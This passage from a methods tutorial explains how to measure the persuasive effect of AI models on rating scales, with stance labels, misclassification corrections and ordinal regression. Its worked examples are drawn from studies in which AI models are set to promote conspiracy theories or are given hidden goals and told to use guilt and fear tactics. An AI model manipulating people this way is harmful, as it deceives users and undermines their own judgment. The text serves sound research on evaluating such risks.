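These figures make it possible to judge a crossing. If *K* is the number of options, *E* the effect on the usual 1-to-*K* score, and *V* the variance of the changes in share across the cutoffs, the smallest unevenness that brings the effect to zero is

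|*E*| / ((*K* − 1)√((*K* − 2)*V*)),

provided that the solution keeps the options in order. In the reversal example, *E* is −0.174 and *V* is 0.0031, which gives 0.45. The corresponding scores are roughly 1, 2.1, 2.5, 2.8 and 5. Few people seem to use a scale that unevenly, so the conclusion that the AI lowered average support is fairly safe, despite the crossing. The caveat is that Kaiser and Lepinteur asked about life satisfaction, and people may space the options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" differently.

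### Trying several scorings

A simpler sensitivity test is to report the effect under a few different scorings. The table compares AI 1 (from the experiment with 1,000 people per group), AI 2 (an invented rival) and the reversal example. AI 2 raises the shares at the four cutoffs by 3, 3, 5 and 11 percentage points, compared with 1, 9, 9 and 3 for AI 1. All scorings run from 0 to 100.

| Scores for the five options | Unevenness | AI 1 | AI 2 | Reversal example |
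|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 0 | +5.5 | +5.5 | −4.4 |
| 0, 33, 50, 67, 100 | 0.19 | +4.3 | +6.0 | −2.8 |
| 0, 17, 50, 83, 100 | 0.19 | +6.7 | +5.0 | −5.9 |
| 0, 20, 40, 60, 100 | 0.20 | +5.0 | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| 0, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0.20 | +4.6 | +5.0 | −4.2 |
| 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5, 100 | 0.50 | +4.3 | +8.3 | 0.0 |

AI 1 and AI 2 both persuade people however the answer options are scored, but which one persuades more depends on the scoring. They tie when the options are evenly spaced. AI 2 leads if the steps at the ends of the scale are larger, and AI 1 leads if the steps in the middle are larger. Both of these uneven spacings are about as uneven as the way people actually use the life-satisfaction scale. A finding that two AI models differ slightly is therefore much less secure than the finding that each of them changes opinions.

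Kaiser and Lepinteur found the same contrast in the wellbeing literature. The signs of the effects of unemployment and income were fairly stable, but the ratio of the unemployment effect to the income effect averaged anywhere from −2 to −5 under plausible scorings. Researchers should be similarly cautious about claims that one AI is twice as persuasive as another. They also found that about 85% of results with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance under a plausible scoring, whereas 95% of those below 0.001 stayed significant under any increasing scoring. The effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion on support for basic income was only just significant, so it would be worth checking whether it stays significant under other plausible scorings.

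### Equal averages with different changes behind them

An accurate average can still leave out something important. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Respondents named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. The researchers then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory.

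In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it. The two shifts differed in size by 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −0.95 to 4.0). Judging by the averages, the AI was about equally good at raising and lowering belief.

The average changes were very similar, but the individual changes differed. Costello and colleagues plotted the share of people who moved at least a given distance, which is the same check as before, applied to changes instead of answers. Belief moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction for 16% of people whose theory it debunked, but for only 7% of people whose theory it promoted. Smaller changes were more common when it promoted the theory, which kept the averages close. So whether debunking or promoting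 is more effective depends on how much more a large change matters than several small ones.

The limits of the slider may explain part of the difference. Someone who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points, and someone who starts below 40 can't fall by 40. The average starting belief was 55, so more people probably lacked room to rise. As a severe case, suppose that 40% of those who heard the theory promoted started above 60, and that everyone who heard it debunked had room to fall by 40. Then about 12% (7/0.6) of those with room to rise moved at least 40 points, compared with 16% of the debunking group. The slider's limits would then account for more than half of the gap. A fairer comparison would match people who started equally far from the end of the slider they were moving towards.

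There was also no group without persuasion, because earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who chatted with an AI about something else. This doesn't affect the 25.7-point gap between the two groups, but it leaves uncertain how much of the gap came from the AI raising belief and how much from lowering it. If belief would have risen by 2 points anyway, the AI would have raised it by 11.6 points in one group and lowered it by 14.1 in the other.

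An average over several AI models can be even more misleading. In the fourth experiment, the researchers instructed four models to promote the theories. Belief rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 14.0 with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. The equally weighted average is a rise of 11.6 points, but no model had an effect close to that.

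## Turning ratings into stance labels

Because an average shift in attitude doesn't show how many people an AI persuaded, many researchers give each participant a stance label and count the labels. Each method of assigning labels loses some information.

The simplest way to assign a stance label is to ask people which side they are on. Noels and colleagues describe an election study that did this with a simulated vote. People then decide for themselves where the boundary lies, but a hesitant supporter and a devoted one give the same answer. Undecided people also have to pick a side if the question has no neutral option.

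Researchers can also collect ratings and divide the scale into categories afterwards. This keeps the original answers, so anyone can try different boundaries, but the researcher chooses where to put them. Someone who answers 55 on a slider might have called herself undecided if asked.

Finally, a coder or a language model can read what people wrote and assign a stance label. This needs no extra question and works on old transcripts. But it adds labeling mistakes, and people may write things in a debate that they wouldn't say in a survey.

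### How much information a cut removes

Cutting a rating scale into two labels also makes a study less precise. If answers follow a normal distribution and the AI shifts everyone slightly, a cut at the median keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information about the shift, so a study of 1,000 people is about as precise as one of 640 people that uses the full scale. If only 10% of people are above the cut, the cut keeps 34% of the information.

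Turning ratings into stance labels loses more information when researchers adjust for the first rating, because that rating predicts the second rating better than it predicts which side of the cutoff someone ends up on. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, splitting at the median keeps only about 39% of the information, but the labels require no assumption about the distances between answers.

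### Google DeepMind's rule for flips and strengthening

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change with labels when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. Their nine studies covered public policy, investing and health supplements, each in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. About a third of participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with the AI, which had a hidden goal of moving them to one side. One version of the AI was also instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear, while the other was given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

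Participants who initially opposed the AI's side could only "flip", by crossing 50 on the 0–100 scale, and everyone else could only "strengthen". An appendix defines strengthening as moving at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who starts at 60 must reach 80 if the AI argues for a higher score.

| Answer before and after, with the AI arguing for a higher score | Movement | Label |
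|---|---|---|
| 49 → 51 | +2 | Flipped |
| 5 → 45 | +40 | Not flipped |
| 51 → 75 | +24 | Not strengthened |
| 51 → 76 | +25 | Strengthened |
| 51 → 95 | +44 | Strengthened |
| 98 → 99 | +1 | Strengthened |
| 80 → 60 | −20 | Not strengthened |

The person in the last row gets the same label as someone who never moved, so the metric can't distinguish an AI that fails to persuade from one that backfires. The cutoff also differs slightly between topics. In the health studies, an opponent who ends at exactly 50 counts as having flipped, but in the policy studies she must pass 50.

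Requiring people to halve the remaining distance is a reasonable way to handle the ceiling, because a fixed requirement of 20 points would make it impossible for anyone above 80 to strengthen. But near the end of the scale, a slip of the finger is enough to count as strengthening. Someone who starts at 100 has no distance left, so staying there must either always count or never count. The same rule applies to the cards, so slips alone shouldn't create a difference between the groups, but they do make a real one harder to detect.

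### What the evaluation found

Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios relative to the cards. Their appendix also gives the counts, from which anyone can calculate the underlying shares:

| | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
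| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. That is right relative to the cards. The manipulative AI's odds ratio for strengthening was 4.76 in finance and 1.04 in health. But this AI strengthened the views of more people in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The odds ratios differ so much because the cards strengthened the views of 58% of people in health and only 17% in finance.

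Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the cards may explain part of the difference. The health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. The threshold may also have been harder to reach in finance, where a cautious investor has good reason not to put nearly everything into one fund. Without a group that read nothing, we can't tell from the data in which domain people were easiest to persuade.

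In health, the AI that had only a goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did, with an odds ratio of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). The AI may have pushed people away from its side, or moved them towards it less than the cards did. It may also have moved them further towards its side on average, but less often past the halfway mark. Suppose everyone starts at 60. The cards move half of the readers to 85 and leave the rest at 60, so the average gain is 12.5 points and 50% strengthen. The AI moves 40% of people to 85 and everyone else to 78. Its average gain is 20.8 points, but only 40% strengthen, so the odds ratio is 0.67.

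That last possibility seems unlikely here. The same AI also flipped somewhat fewer opponents than the cards did, although that difference could be chance. Participants rated its knowledge of health at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for policy. The simplest explanation is that it argued poorly and the reviews were good. The average change in each group would help to answer the separate question of whether the AI backfired.

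The labels also affect one of the paper's broader conclusions. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of messages from the manipulative version of the AI contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the version that had only a goal. Because outcomes often did not differ significantly between the two versions, the researchers suggest that more manipulation does not necessarily mean more success. Yet the manipulative version had the higher share in all six rows of the table, and three of the differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. More might have been significant if the analysis had used the full rating scale.

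Participants could also take actions, such as signing a petition. In the policy studies, 34% of those who read the cards signed a petition for the side that the cards favoured, compared with 39% and 40% of those who talked with the two versions of the AI. These signatures are not fully independent of the ratings, because each participant saw only a petition that matched their final answer. Someone who moved from 49 to 51 could therefore sign for the AI's side, while someone who moved from 5 to 45 could not.

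In health and policy, Indian participants were less likely than participants elsewhere to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to make commitments such as signing or paying. They may have been more willing to act on a given belief. But they may also have used the slider differently or started from different positions, either of which could change how many people met the threshold for a strengthened belief.

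### One answer after the conversation

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked for the label directly. Their 1,523 American participants chose "support" or "oppose" for four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, they were randomly assigned either to chat with an AI for three minutes first or to answer straight away. The researchers instructed some AIs to argue the conservative or liberal side. They didn't tell others to take a side, but chose them because they had leaned one way on that topic in earlier tests. A neutral AI presented both sides.

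The outcome was whether the person's answer matched the side the AI argued for or leaned towards. Across all the persuasive and leaning AIs, people moved 3.5 percentage points in that direction (odds ratio 1.48, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.72). Instructing an AI to argue a side moved people 10.6 points more than letting it talk naturally. The AIs without such instructions had an estimated effect of −0.2 points (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17).

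The 3.5-point figure is therefore an average of a large effect and one near zero, so it depends on how many people got each kind of AI. The researchers deliberately assigned more conversations to the uninstructed AIs, whose effect was harder to detect. With equal numbers, the average would have been about 5 points.

For the uninstructed AIs, the researchers preregistered the smallest effect they would consider meaningful as an odds ratio of 1.25 for a single AI, or about 1.56 (1.25 × 1.25) for the contrast between a conservative and a liberal one. The upper end of the interval, 1.17, is well below 1.56, so the study gives good evidence against an effect of that size.

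However, 1.56 is a demanding threshold. Even the pooled result of 1.48 falls short of it, and Aldahoul and colleagues describe that effect as at least as large as those of professional campaign advertising. Judging from their published figures, an odds ratio of 1.56 corresponds to about 4 percentage points, and 1.17 to about 1.4. The advertising studies they cite found effects on vote choice of 0.7 to 2.3 points. This experiment therefore does not rule out that an ordinary chat with an uninstructed AI could move as many people as some campaign advertisements do.

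The single answer also cannot show movement within a side. If an uninstructed AI makes firm opponents of gun control a little less firm, they still answer "oppose". A slider might detect this shift, although it would not yet change their votes.

### Counting every rise as a success

Shanghai AI Laboratory used a looser rule in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers persuasive conversations between 8,913 people and ten models on nine topics. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after the conversation. The *shift value* is the distance they moved in the intended direction, and the *success rate* is the share of people whose shift was above zero.

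A shift of one point therefore counts as much as a shift of nine. The success rate also isn't zero when nobody is persuaded. If a quarter of people happen to answer one point higher the second time and a quarter one point lower, the average shift is zero but the success rate is 25%. Subtracting the share who moved the wrong way would remove this error, as would comparing the rate with a control group's.

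The models also appear to differ more when measured by success rate than by average shift. The average shift ranged from 1.83 to 2.36 points, so the highest was 29% above the lowest. The success rate ranged from 41.1% to 63.1%, a relative difference of 54%.

The metrics can even rank models in opposite orders. In a later edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a language model in place of the person being persuaded. The results provide little evidence about human attitudes, but they illustrate the metrics well. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the persuader tried to manipulate the other model's vote.

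| Persuader | Average shift | Any shift in the intended direction | Vote manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.87 | 98.8% | 77.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 4.37 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 3.64 | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.25 | 95.5% | 87.5% |

Qwen3-Max nearly always moved its target, but usually only modestly. Seed-OSS-36B failed more often but moved its target further when it succeeded. Doubao Seed 1.8 had the lowest success rate of all ten models in the attitude test and the highest in the voting test. A regulator who wanted to restrict the most persuasive model would first have to decide which of these measures reflects the danger.

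### Labels from a language model

*The persuasive power of large language models*, the experiment with the supposedly American and Chinese chatbots, also measured stance from the conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated each of the participants' 1,209 messages from 0 to 100 for agreement with the debated statement. It was given one message at a time and was not told which chatbot the person was talking with.

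The researchers also used embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They measured where each message fell on a line between the statement and its opposite.

GPT-5.5's ratings of individual messages correlated fairly well with two versions of the embedding measure, at 0.55 and 0.65. Change was harder to detect. The change people reported in the survey correlated only modestly with the change in GPT-5.5's rating from their first message to their third, and did not correlate significantly with the change in the embedding measure.

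The chatbot argued against everyone's first answer, so supporters tended to move down and opponents up. A method that recognised only which side people started on would therefore predict the direction of their change, even if it couldn't detect any movement. The researchers avoided this problem by flipping the scales first, and they warn that correlations without the flip are much too high.

The choice of measure also changed one of the study's findings. In the survey, people moved about equally far on the political topic (government surveillance) and the non-political one (whether social media makes people stupid). According to GPT-5.5's ratings, they moved 14 points on surveillance and 23 points on social media between their first and third messages. Both results may be accurate, because someone can concede a point in a debate without changing her overall opinion, and explicit concessions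 roughly tripled after the first message.

Vocabulary can also skew a classifier's ratings. A toxicity classifier run on the same messages rated the social media debates as far more toxic, largely because participants kept repeating the word "stupid" from the statement. When the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones, the difference between the topics shrank by about 90%.

Some texts have no obvious label. Aldahoul and colleagues had three language models label AI replies to political questions as conservative, liberal or neutral. Agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.38 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Akbulut and colleagues tested the language model they used to find manipulative tactics in the AI's messages. It was right 95% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but matched people's labels only 57% of the time on a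 set chosen to include difficult cases. These tests used text written by AI, but what participants write in a persuasion study can be at least as ambiguous, especially while they are changing their minds.

### How wrong labels distort an effect

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 85% of supporters and 90% of non-supporters. In the earlier example with 1,000 people per group, the AI raised support from 35% to 44%. The classifier would report

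0.85 × 35% + 0.10 × 65% = 36.3% in the control group, and

0.85 × 44% + 0.10 × 56% = 43.0% in the AI group.

The effect shrinks from 9 percentage points to 6.75. When the error rates are the same in both groups, the reported effect is the true effect multiplied by a factor of the two accuracies' sum minus 1, here 0.85 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.75. The direction stays correct as long as the classifier does better than guessing.

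Errors that differ between the groups are more serious. People who have just debated with an AI may write "that's a fair point" while still opposing the policy. If the classifier therefore labels only 80% of non-supporters correctly in the AI group, measured support there is 48.6%, and the measured effect grows to 12.4 points. If the AI had persuaded nobody, measured support would still rise by 6.5 points, and a larger study would make this false result look more certain.

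Researchers can correct the labels by having people code a random sample of the texts from *each* group, without knowing which group a text came from. The corrected share is

model's share in all texts + (hand-coded share − model's share in the sample).

Suppose coders read 200 texts per group:

| | Model, all 1,000 | Model, sample of 200 | Coders, sample of 200 | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
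| Control | 36.3% | 36.5% | 35.0% | 34.8% |
| AI | 48.6% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 44.1% |

The corrected effect is 9.3 points, close to the true 9. One correction for both groups would not work, because the classifier makes different mistakes in each.

The correction raises the standard error of the effect from 2.2 points to about 4.1, because it is estimated from a small sample. Using only the 400 hand-coded texts and ignoring the classifier would give a standard error of 4.9, so the other 1,600 labels improve precision only modestly. An analysis that treats all 2,000 labels as correct greatly overstates its precision. More hand-coding or a better classifier would reduce the standard error of the corrected effect.

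This method also assumes that the coders are right. Careful coders may be the best available standard for what someone wrote, but her own survey answer is usually a better measure of what she believes, and most persuasion experiments already collect it.

### When a yes or no is the right measure

Many of the outcomes that people worry about have only two values, such as whether someone votes for a proposal in a referendum or signs a petition. A campaign that moves a million firm opponents from 5 to 45 on a slider may still win none of their votes, in which case a measure that ignores this movement correctly shows no gain. The comparison between AI and campaign advertising was possible only because Aldahoul and colleagues measured something close to a vote.

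Readers can also understand "Support rose from 35% to 44%" without an explanation of SDs or latent attitudes, and the statement is true no matter how far apart the answers on the scale are. An odds ratio is harder to understand, so the shares belong beside it.

This defence is strongest when people choose the label themselves and the real decision has the same options. It is weaker for a threshold that exists only in the analysis, such as half the remaining distance to 100. Researchers who use such a threshold should set it before seeing the data and report whether nearby thresholds give the same result.

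Researchers can also ask for both a rating and a decision. In the basic income experiment, a separate ballot question with the options "yes", "no" and "wouldn't vote" would have let neutral participants decide for themselves how to vote.

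## Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression uses all the thresholds between answer options on a rating scale, whereas a stance label uses only one. It estimates where the thresholds lie instead of assuming that they are evenly spaced. The most common version for ratings is the cumulative model, which describes the probability of answering above each threshold.

### Fitting the model to 2,000 answers

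In the invented experiment with 1,000 people per group, the AI raised the average answer from 2.85 to 3.07. For these data, the cumulative model has two common forms:

probit: P(answer above *k*) = Φ(β × AI − τ*k*)

logit: log odds of an answer above *k* = β × AI − τ*k*

Here AI is 1 for someone who talked with the AI and 0 for someone in the control group, τ*k* is the threshold above option *k*, and β is the AI's effect on the latent attitude. The probit form assumes latent attitudes follow a normal distribution, while the logit form assumes a logistic distribution, which has a similar bell shape with slightly thicker tails.

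The latent scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so software fixes both. It usually sets the control group's mean to 0 and its SD to 1 in the probit model or π/√3 (about 1.81) in the logit model. It then estimates the thresholds and β from the data.

*Ordinal Models* calculates thresholds by hand for a question about mood, and the same method works here. In the control group, 20% answered 1, so the lowest threshold is −0.84, the point with 20% of a normal curve below it. Another 25% answered 2, so the next threshold has 45% of the curve below it, at −0.13. The remaining two are at 0.39 and 1.04. "Somewhat disagree" therefore covers 0.72 SD of latent attitude, "neither" 0.51 and "somewhat agree" 0.65. Software estimates the thresholds from both groups, so its values differ slightly.

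The probit model gives β = 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24), which means the AI raised the average latent attitude by 0.15 SD. Scoring the answers 1 to 5 gave almost the same result, 0.16 SD.

The logit model gives β = 0.29. Raising *e* to that power turns it into an odds ratio of 1.33 (1.14 to 1.56), so at every threshold the odds of answering above it are 33% higher with the AI. The logit thresholds are −1.28, −0.25, 0.57 and 1.77. Reversing the sign of a threshold gives the control group's log odds of answering above it. For an answer of 4 or 5, the predicted shares are

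1/(1 + e^0.57) = 36% in the control group, and

1/(1 + e^(0.57 − 0.29)) = 43% in the AI group.

Some programs model the chance of answering *at or below* an option, which can reverse the sign of every coefficient. Comparing the predicted share of answers for each option with the raw share is a quick way to catch a misreading.

### One odds ratio at every cut

The model has only one β, so it assumes that the AI multiplies the odds by the same amount at all four cuts. Statisticians call this the proportional odds assumption. In the example, it doesn't hold exactly:

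| Answer | Observed odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Observed change in share | Change predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 1.07 (0.85 to 1.33) | +1.0 points | +4.5 points |
| 3 or higher | 1.45 (1.22 to 1.74) | +9.0 points | +6.9 points |
| 4 or higher | 1.46 (1.22 to 1.75) | +9.0 points | +6.8 points |
| 5 | 1.24 (0.98 to 1.58) | +3.0 points | +3.9 points |

The four intervals overlap, but the same people contribute to every row, so a proper test has to compare the rows jointly. Comparing how many people gave each answer with how many the model predicts gives *p* ≈ 0.005, so the assumption fails.

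How much this matters depends on the claim being made. The model's four predicted changes add up to 22 percentage points, so it reproduces the mean shift of 0.22. It also reproduces the 54.6% chance that a random person from the AI group scores higher than a random control, with ties counting half, because testing whether β is zero is nearly the same as a rank test on the two groups. The odds ratio of 1.33 is therefore a fair summary of whether the AI group tends to answer higher, but a poor guide to the change at a particular cut. For example, the model estimates that the AI moved 4.5% of people out of "strongly disagree", while the observed figure is 1%.

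A single odds ratio is much more misleading in the earlier reversal example, where the AI raised the latent mean but also spread opinions out. The odds ratios at the four cuts are 0.03, 0.19, 0.56 and 1.19. A single odds ratio fitted to all four would be close to 1, and a reader would conclude that the AI did almost nothing.

With 150 people per group, the test would usually miss departures as large as those in the table, while with 50,000 per group it would detect departures too small to matter. Plotting the observed shares beside the predicted ones is more useful than a *p*-value alone.

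### Relaxing the assumption

A *partial proportional odds* model lets chosen predictors have a different coefficient at each cut, while the others keep a single coefficient. If the AI's effect is allowed to differ at each cut in the example, the model returns the four observed odds ratios. These are accurate, but they no longer summarize the effect in one number, and each estimate is less precise than the single odds ratio. The model can also make impossible predictions. If a predictor raises the share answering 4 or higher faster than the share answering 3 or higher, the first share eventually exceeds the second, and the predicted share answering exactly 3 becomes negative.

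An *unequal-variance* model keeps one shift but lets the groups differ in spread:

P(answer above *k*) = Φ((β × AI − τ*k*)/σ),

where σ is 1 in the control group and free in the AI group. In the reversal example, this model recovers the shift of 0.2 and the SD of 1.8, because those assumptions generated the data. In the experiment with 1,000 people per group, it barely helps. The AI group's SD comes out only about 5% larger, and the misfit remains, because the AI moved people mainly across the middle cuts, and a wider curve doesn't do that.

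Programs often report spread indirectly. *Ordinal Models* analyses 1,160 people at festivals who rated their mood from 1 to 6. Those who had used hallucinogens in the past 24 hours were 0.39 SD higher in latent mood (0.21 to 0.56). Allowing unequal spreads changes the difference only slightly, to 0.37. The output then includes a "disc" coefficient of 0.08, which is the logarithm of 1/σ, so the users' SD is e^(−0.08) = 0.92. The coefficient's interval, −0.08 to 0.24, includes 0, which corresponds to equal spreads. Nobody assigned the drugs at random, so the difference in mood may have other causes.

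### GPT-4 against human debaters

The best-known use of ordinal regression in AI persuasion is the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which had 900 American participants. Participants debated either a person or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topics fell into three groups by how strongly people already felt about them. The experiment had 50 debates for each of the 12 combinations of opponent type, access to personal information and topic group.

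An earlier version, with 820 participants, sets out the statistical model. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, modelled the flipped final answer, for which higher means closer to the opponent:

log odds of a final answer at or below *a* = β*a* + β*Aa* · first answer − β*T* · condition

The subscript *a* marks the coefficients that may change from cut to cut, which are those of the first answer but not those of the debate condition. The researchers chose this model because a test rejected proportional odds for the first answer but not for the conditions. With 150 people in most conditions, the failure to reject is weak evidence that the effect of GPT-4 was the same at every cut. A positive β*T* means higher final answers, while a positive β*Aa* means lower ones.

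The first answer is itself a rating, and it can be entered in the model in several ways. Entering it as a number assumes that starting at 2 instead of 1 matters as much as starting at 5 instead of 4. Salvi and colleagues used backward-difference coding, which gives a separate coefficient to each step between adjacent ratings. This makes the coefficients easier to read, but the model would fit exactly as well with five unordered categories, because four free steps can reproduce any pattern. The steps can point in different directions, although they describe the coding as preserving the order. With four steps at four cuts, the model has 16 coefficients for the first answer alone, estimated from 750 participants. A monotonic predictor, which requires every step to have the same direction, would be more parsimonious.

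The published results compare each condition with ordinary debates between humans:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of a higher answer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% therefore compares GPT-4 *with* personal information to humans *without* it. Those groups differ in two ways, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. That requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it. The original article reported this difference as significant (*p* = 0.04) because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a rise of 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and *p* = 0.07. Personalisation may well have helped, but the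 experiment doesn't establish that it did.

What does an 81.2% rise in odds look like? It depends on the starting share:

- From 50%, the odds rise from 1 to 1.812, and the share becomes 1.812/2.812 = 64%.
- From 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.453, and the share becomes 0.453/1.453 = 31%.
- From 80%, the odds rise from 4 to 7.248, and the share becomes 7.248/8.248 = 88%.

The gains are 14, 11 and 8 percentage points. The article's other headline figure, that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when the two opponents weren't equally persuasive, comes from the same arithmetic as the first line. It is exact for a single cut: if we pair participants from the two conditions who gave the same first answer, and keep only the pairs who finish on opposite sides of the cut, the person who debated GPT-4 is on the higher side in 64.4% of them. Across the whole scale, the person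 who debated GPT-4 finishes higher in a slightly smaller share of untied pairs, about 62% if people who debated a human used all five options equally often.

An odds ratio also doesn't show where the comparison group ended up. In the earlier version, people who debated another human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, while those who debated personalised GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards it. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves by writing arguments for their own side before reading the other one. If so, more than half of the gap between the two conditions comes from human opponents failing to offset this self-persuasion. The published linear regression puts the gap at 0.36 points (0.12 to 0.60), which most readers will find easier to judge than 81.2%.

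### How the 81.2% changed in a citation

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used the figure to plan an experiment on how training affects a model's persuasiveness. In their introduction, they correctly identify the comparison group as humans without personal data, but attribute the whole 81.2% to personalisation. They also call 64.4% a "success rate", as if GPT-4 had persuaded that share of people.

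The methods section in Dalmiere and colleagues' paper describes "an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion with personalization". An 81.2% increase in probability would raise a 50% chance of persuasion to 91%, but the same increase in odds would raise it to only 64%. In their sample size calculation, they do treat the figure as an odds ratio. They convert it to a standardised effect of 0.33 and derive a required sample of 731 people.

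The corrected estimate for personalisation, 48.7%, would give an effect of 0.22 instead. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, the same plan would then need about 1,600 people, but the study had 835. Neither estimate was a natural guide, though, because every AI text in the study was personalised. The hypotheses concerned stages of training and the difference between GPT-4 and a neutral text, so the planned effect needed a different source.

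### Why covariates change an odds ratio

The 81.2% also depends on which other variables are in the model. In a randomised experiment, adding a covariate such as the first answer normally barely changes a difference in averages, but it can change an odds ratio even when the groups are perfectly balanced.

Suppose that half of the participants start as opponents and half as supporters. Without the AI, 20% of opponents and 80% of supporters end up in favour. The AI multiplies the odds by 1.812 in both halves:

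| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 20.0% | 31.2% | 11.2 points | 1.81 |
| Supporters | 80.0% | 87.9% | 7.9 points | 1.81 |
| Everyone | 50.0% | 59.5% | 9.5 points | 1.47 |

The overall difference of 9.5 points is the average of the differences in the two halves. The overall odds ratio, however, is 1.47, while the odds ratio in each half is 1.81. Statisticians call this property of odds ratios non-collapsibility. It is not a bias, because both ratios are correct, 1.81 for comparing people who started on the same side and 1.47 for comparing the two groups as a whole.

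The ordinal logit model fixes the SD of the unexplained part of the latent attitude at 1.81. When a covariate explains some of the differences between people, less variation remains unexplained, but the model still sets the SD of what remains to 1.81. Each unit on the latent scale then represents a smaller change in attitude, so the same shift produces a larger coefficient. Two studies can therefore report different odds ratios for the same persuasive effect because only one of them adjusted for baseline attitude.

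Adding a covariate can also distort an estimate. When Salvi and colleagues added whether participants believed their opponent was an AI, the 81.2% estimate fell to 70.2%. Participants formed that belief during or after the debate, and a persuasive opponent may have influenced it. Adjusting for the belief can therefore remove part of the effect, which is a different problem from non-collapsibility.

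Predicted shares avoid most of the confusion. After fitting the model with its covariates, researchers can:

1. predict each participant's chance of choosing each option as if everyone had talked with the AI;
2. repeat the prediction as if nobody had;
3. average both sets of predictions over all participants and subtract.

In the table, this gives 9.5 points however many covariates the model contains, as long as it fits. For the experiment with 1,000 people per group, the proportional odds model gives these shares:

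| Answer | Control: observed | Control: predicted | AI: observed | AI: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 22.2% | 17.0% | 19.8% |
| 3 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 21.6% | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 14.5% | 18.0% | 18.5% |

The same model can estimate the mean shift, because multiplying each predicted share by its category's score and adding the results gives a predicted average. The confidence interval should also come from the model, for example by refitting it to many resampled versions of the data.

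### Sliders

A model of responses on a slider with 101 positions could have 100 thresholds. Some software can fit that many, but the model may fail to converge, especially when few people chose some of the positions. A slider with six positions, like the one in the experiment with supposedly American and Chinese chatbots, doesn't have this problem.

Slider answers also pile up at 0, 50 and 100. A normal distribution doesn't have these peaks, and a model based on it can predict answers below 0 or above 100. Beta regression fits a flexible curve to answers rescaled to between 0 and 1, which keeps predictions in range, but it can't handle answers of exactly 0 or 1. Researchers sometimes get around this by moving the data slightly inward, for instance by turning 100 into 99.5. This treats total agreement as just another high answer, and the result can depend on the size of the adjustment.

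Ordered beta regression, which the political scientist Robert Kubinec developed, combines a beta curve with two thresholds. Let η be a person's predicted position on the latent scale, and let L(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns log odds into a probability. With a lower threshold *c*1 and an upper threshold *c*2, the model is

P(answer is 0) = 1 − L(η − *c*1),

P(answer is 100) = L(η − *c*2),

and everyone else's answers follow a beta curve with an average of 100 × L(η).

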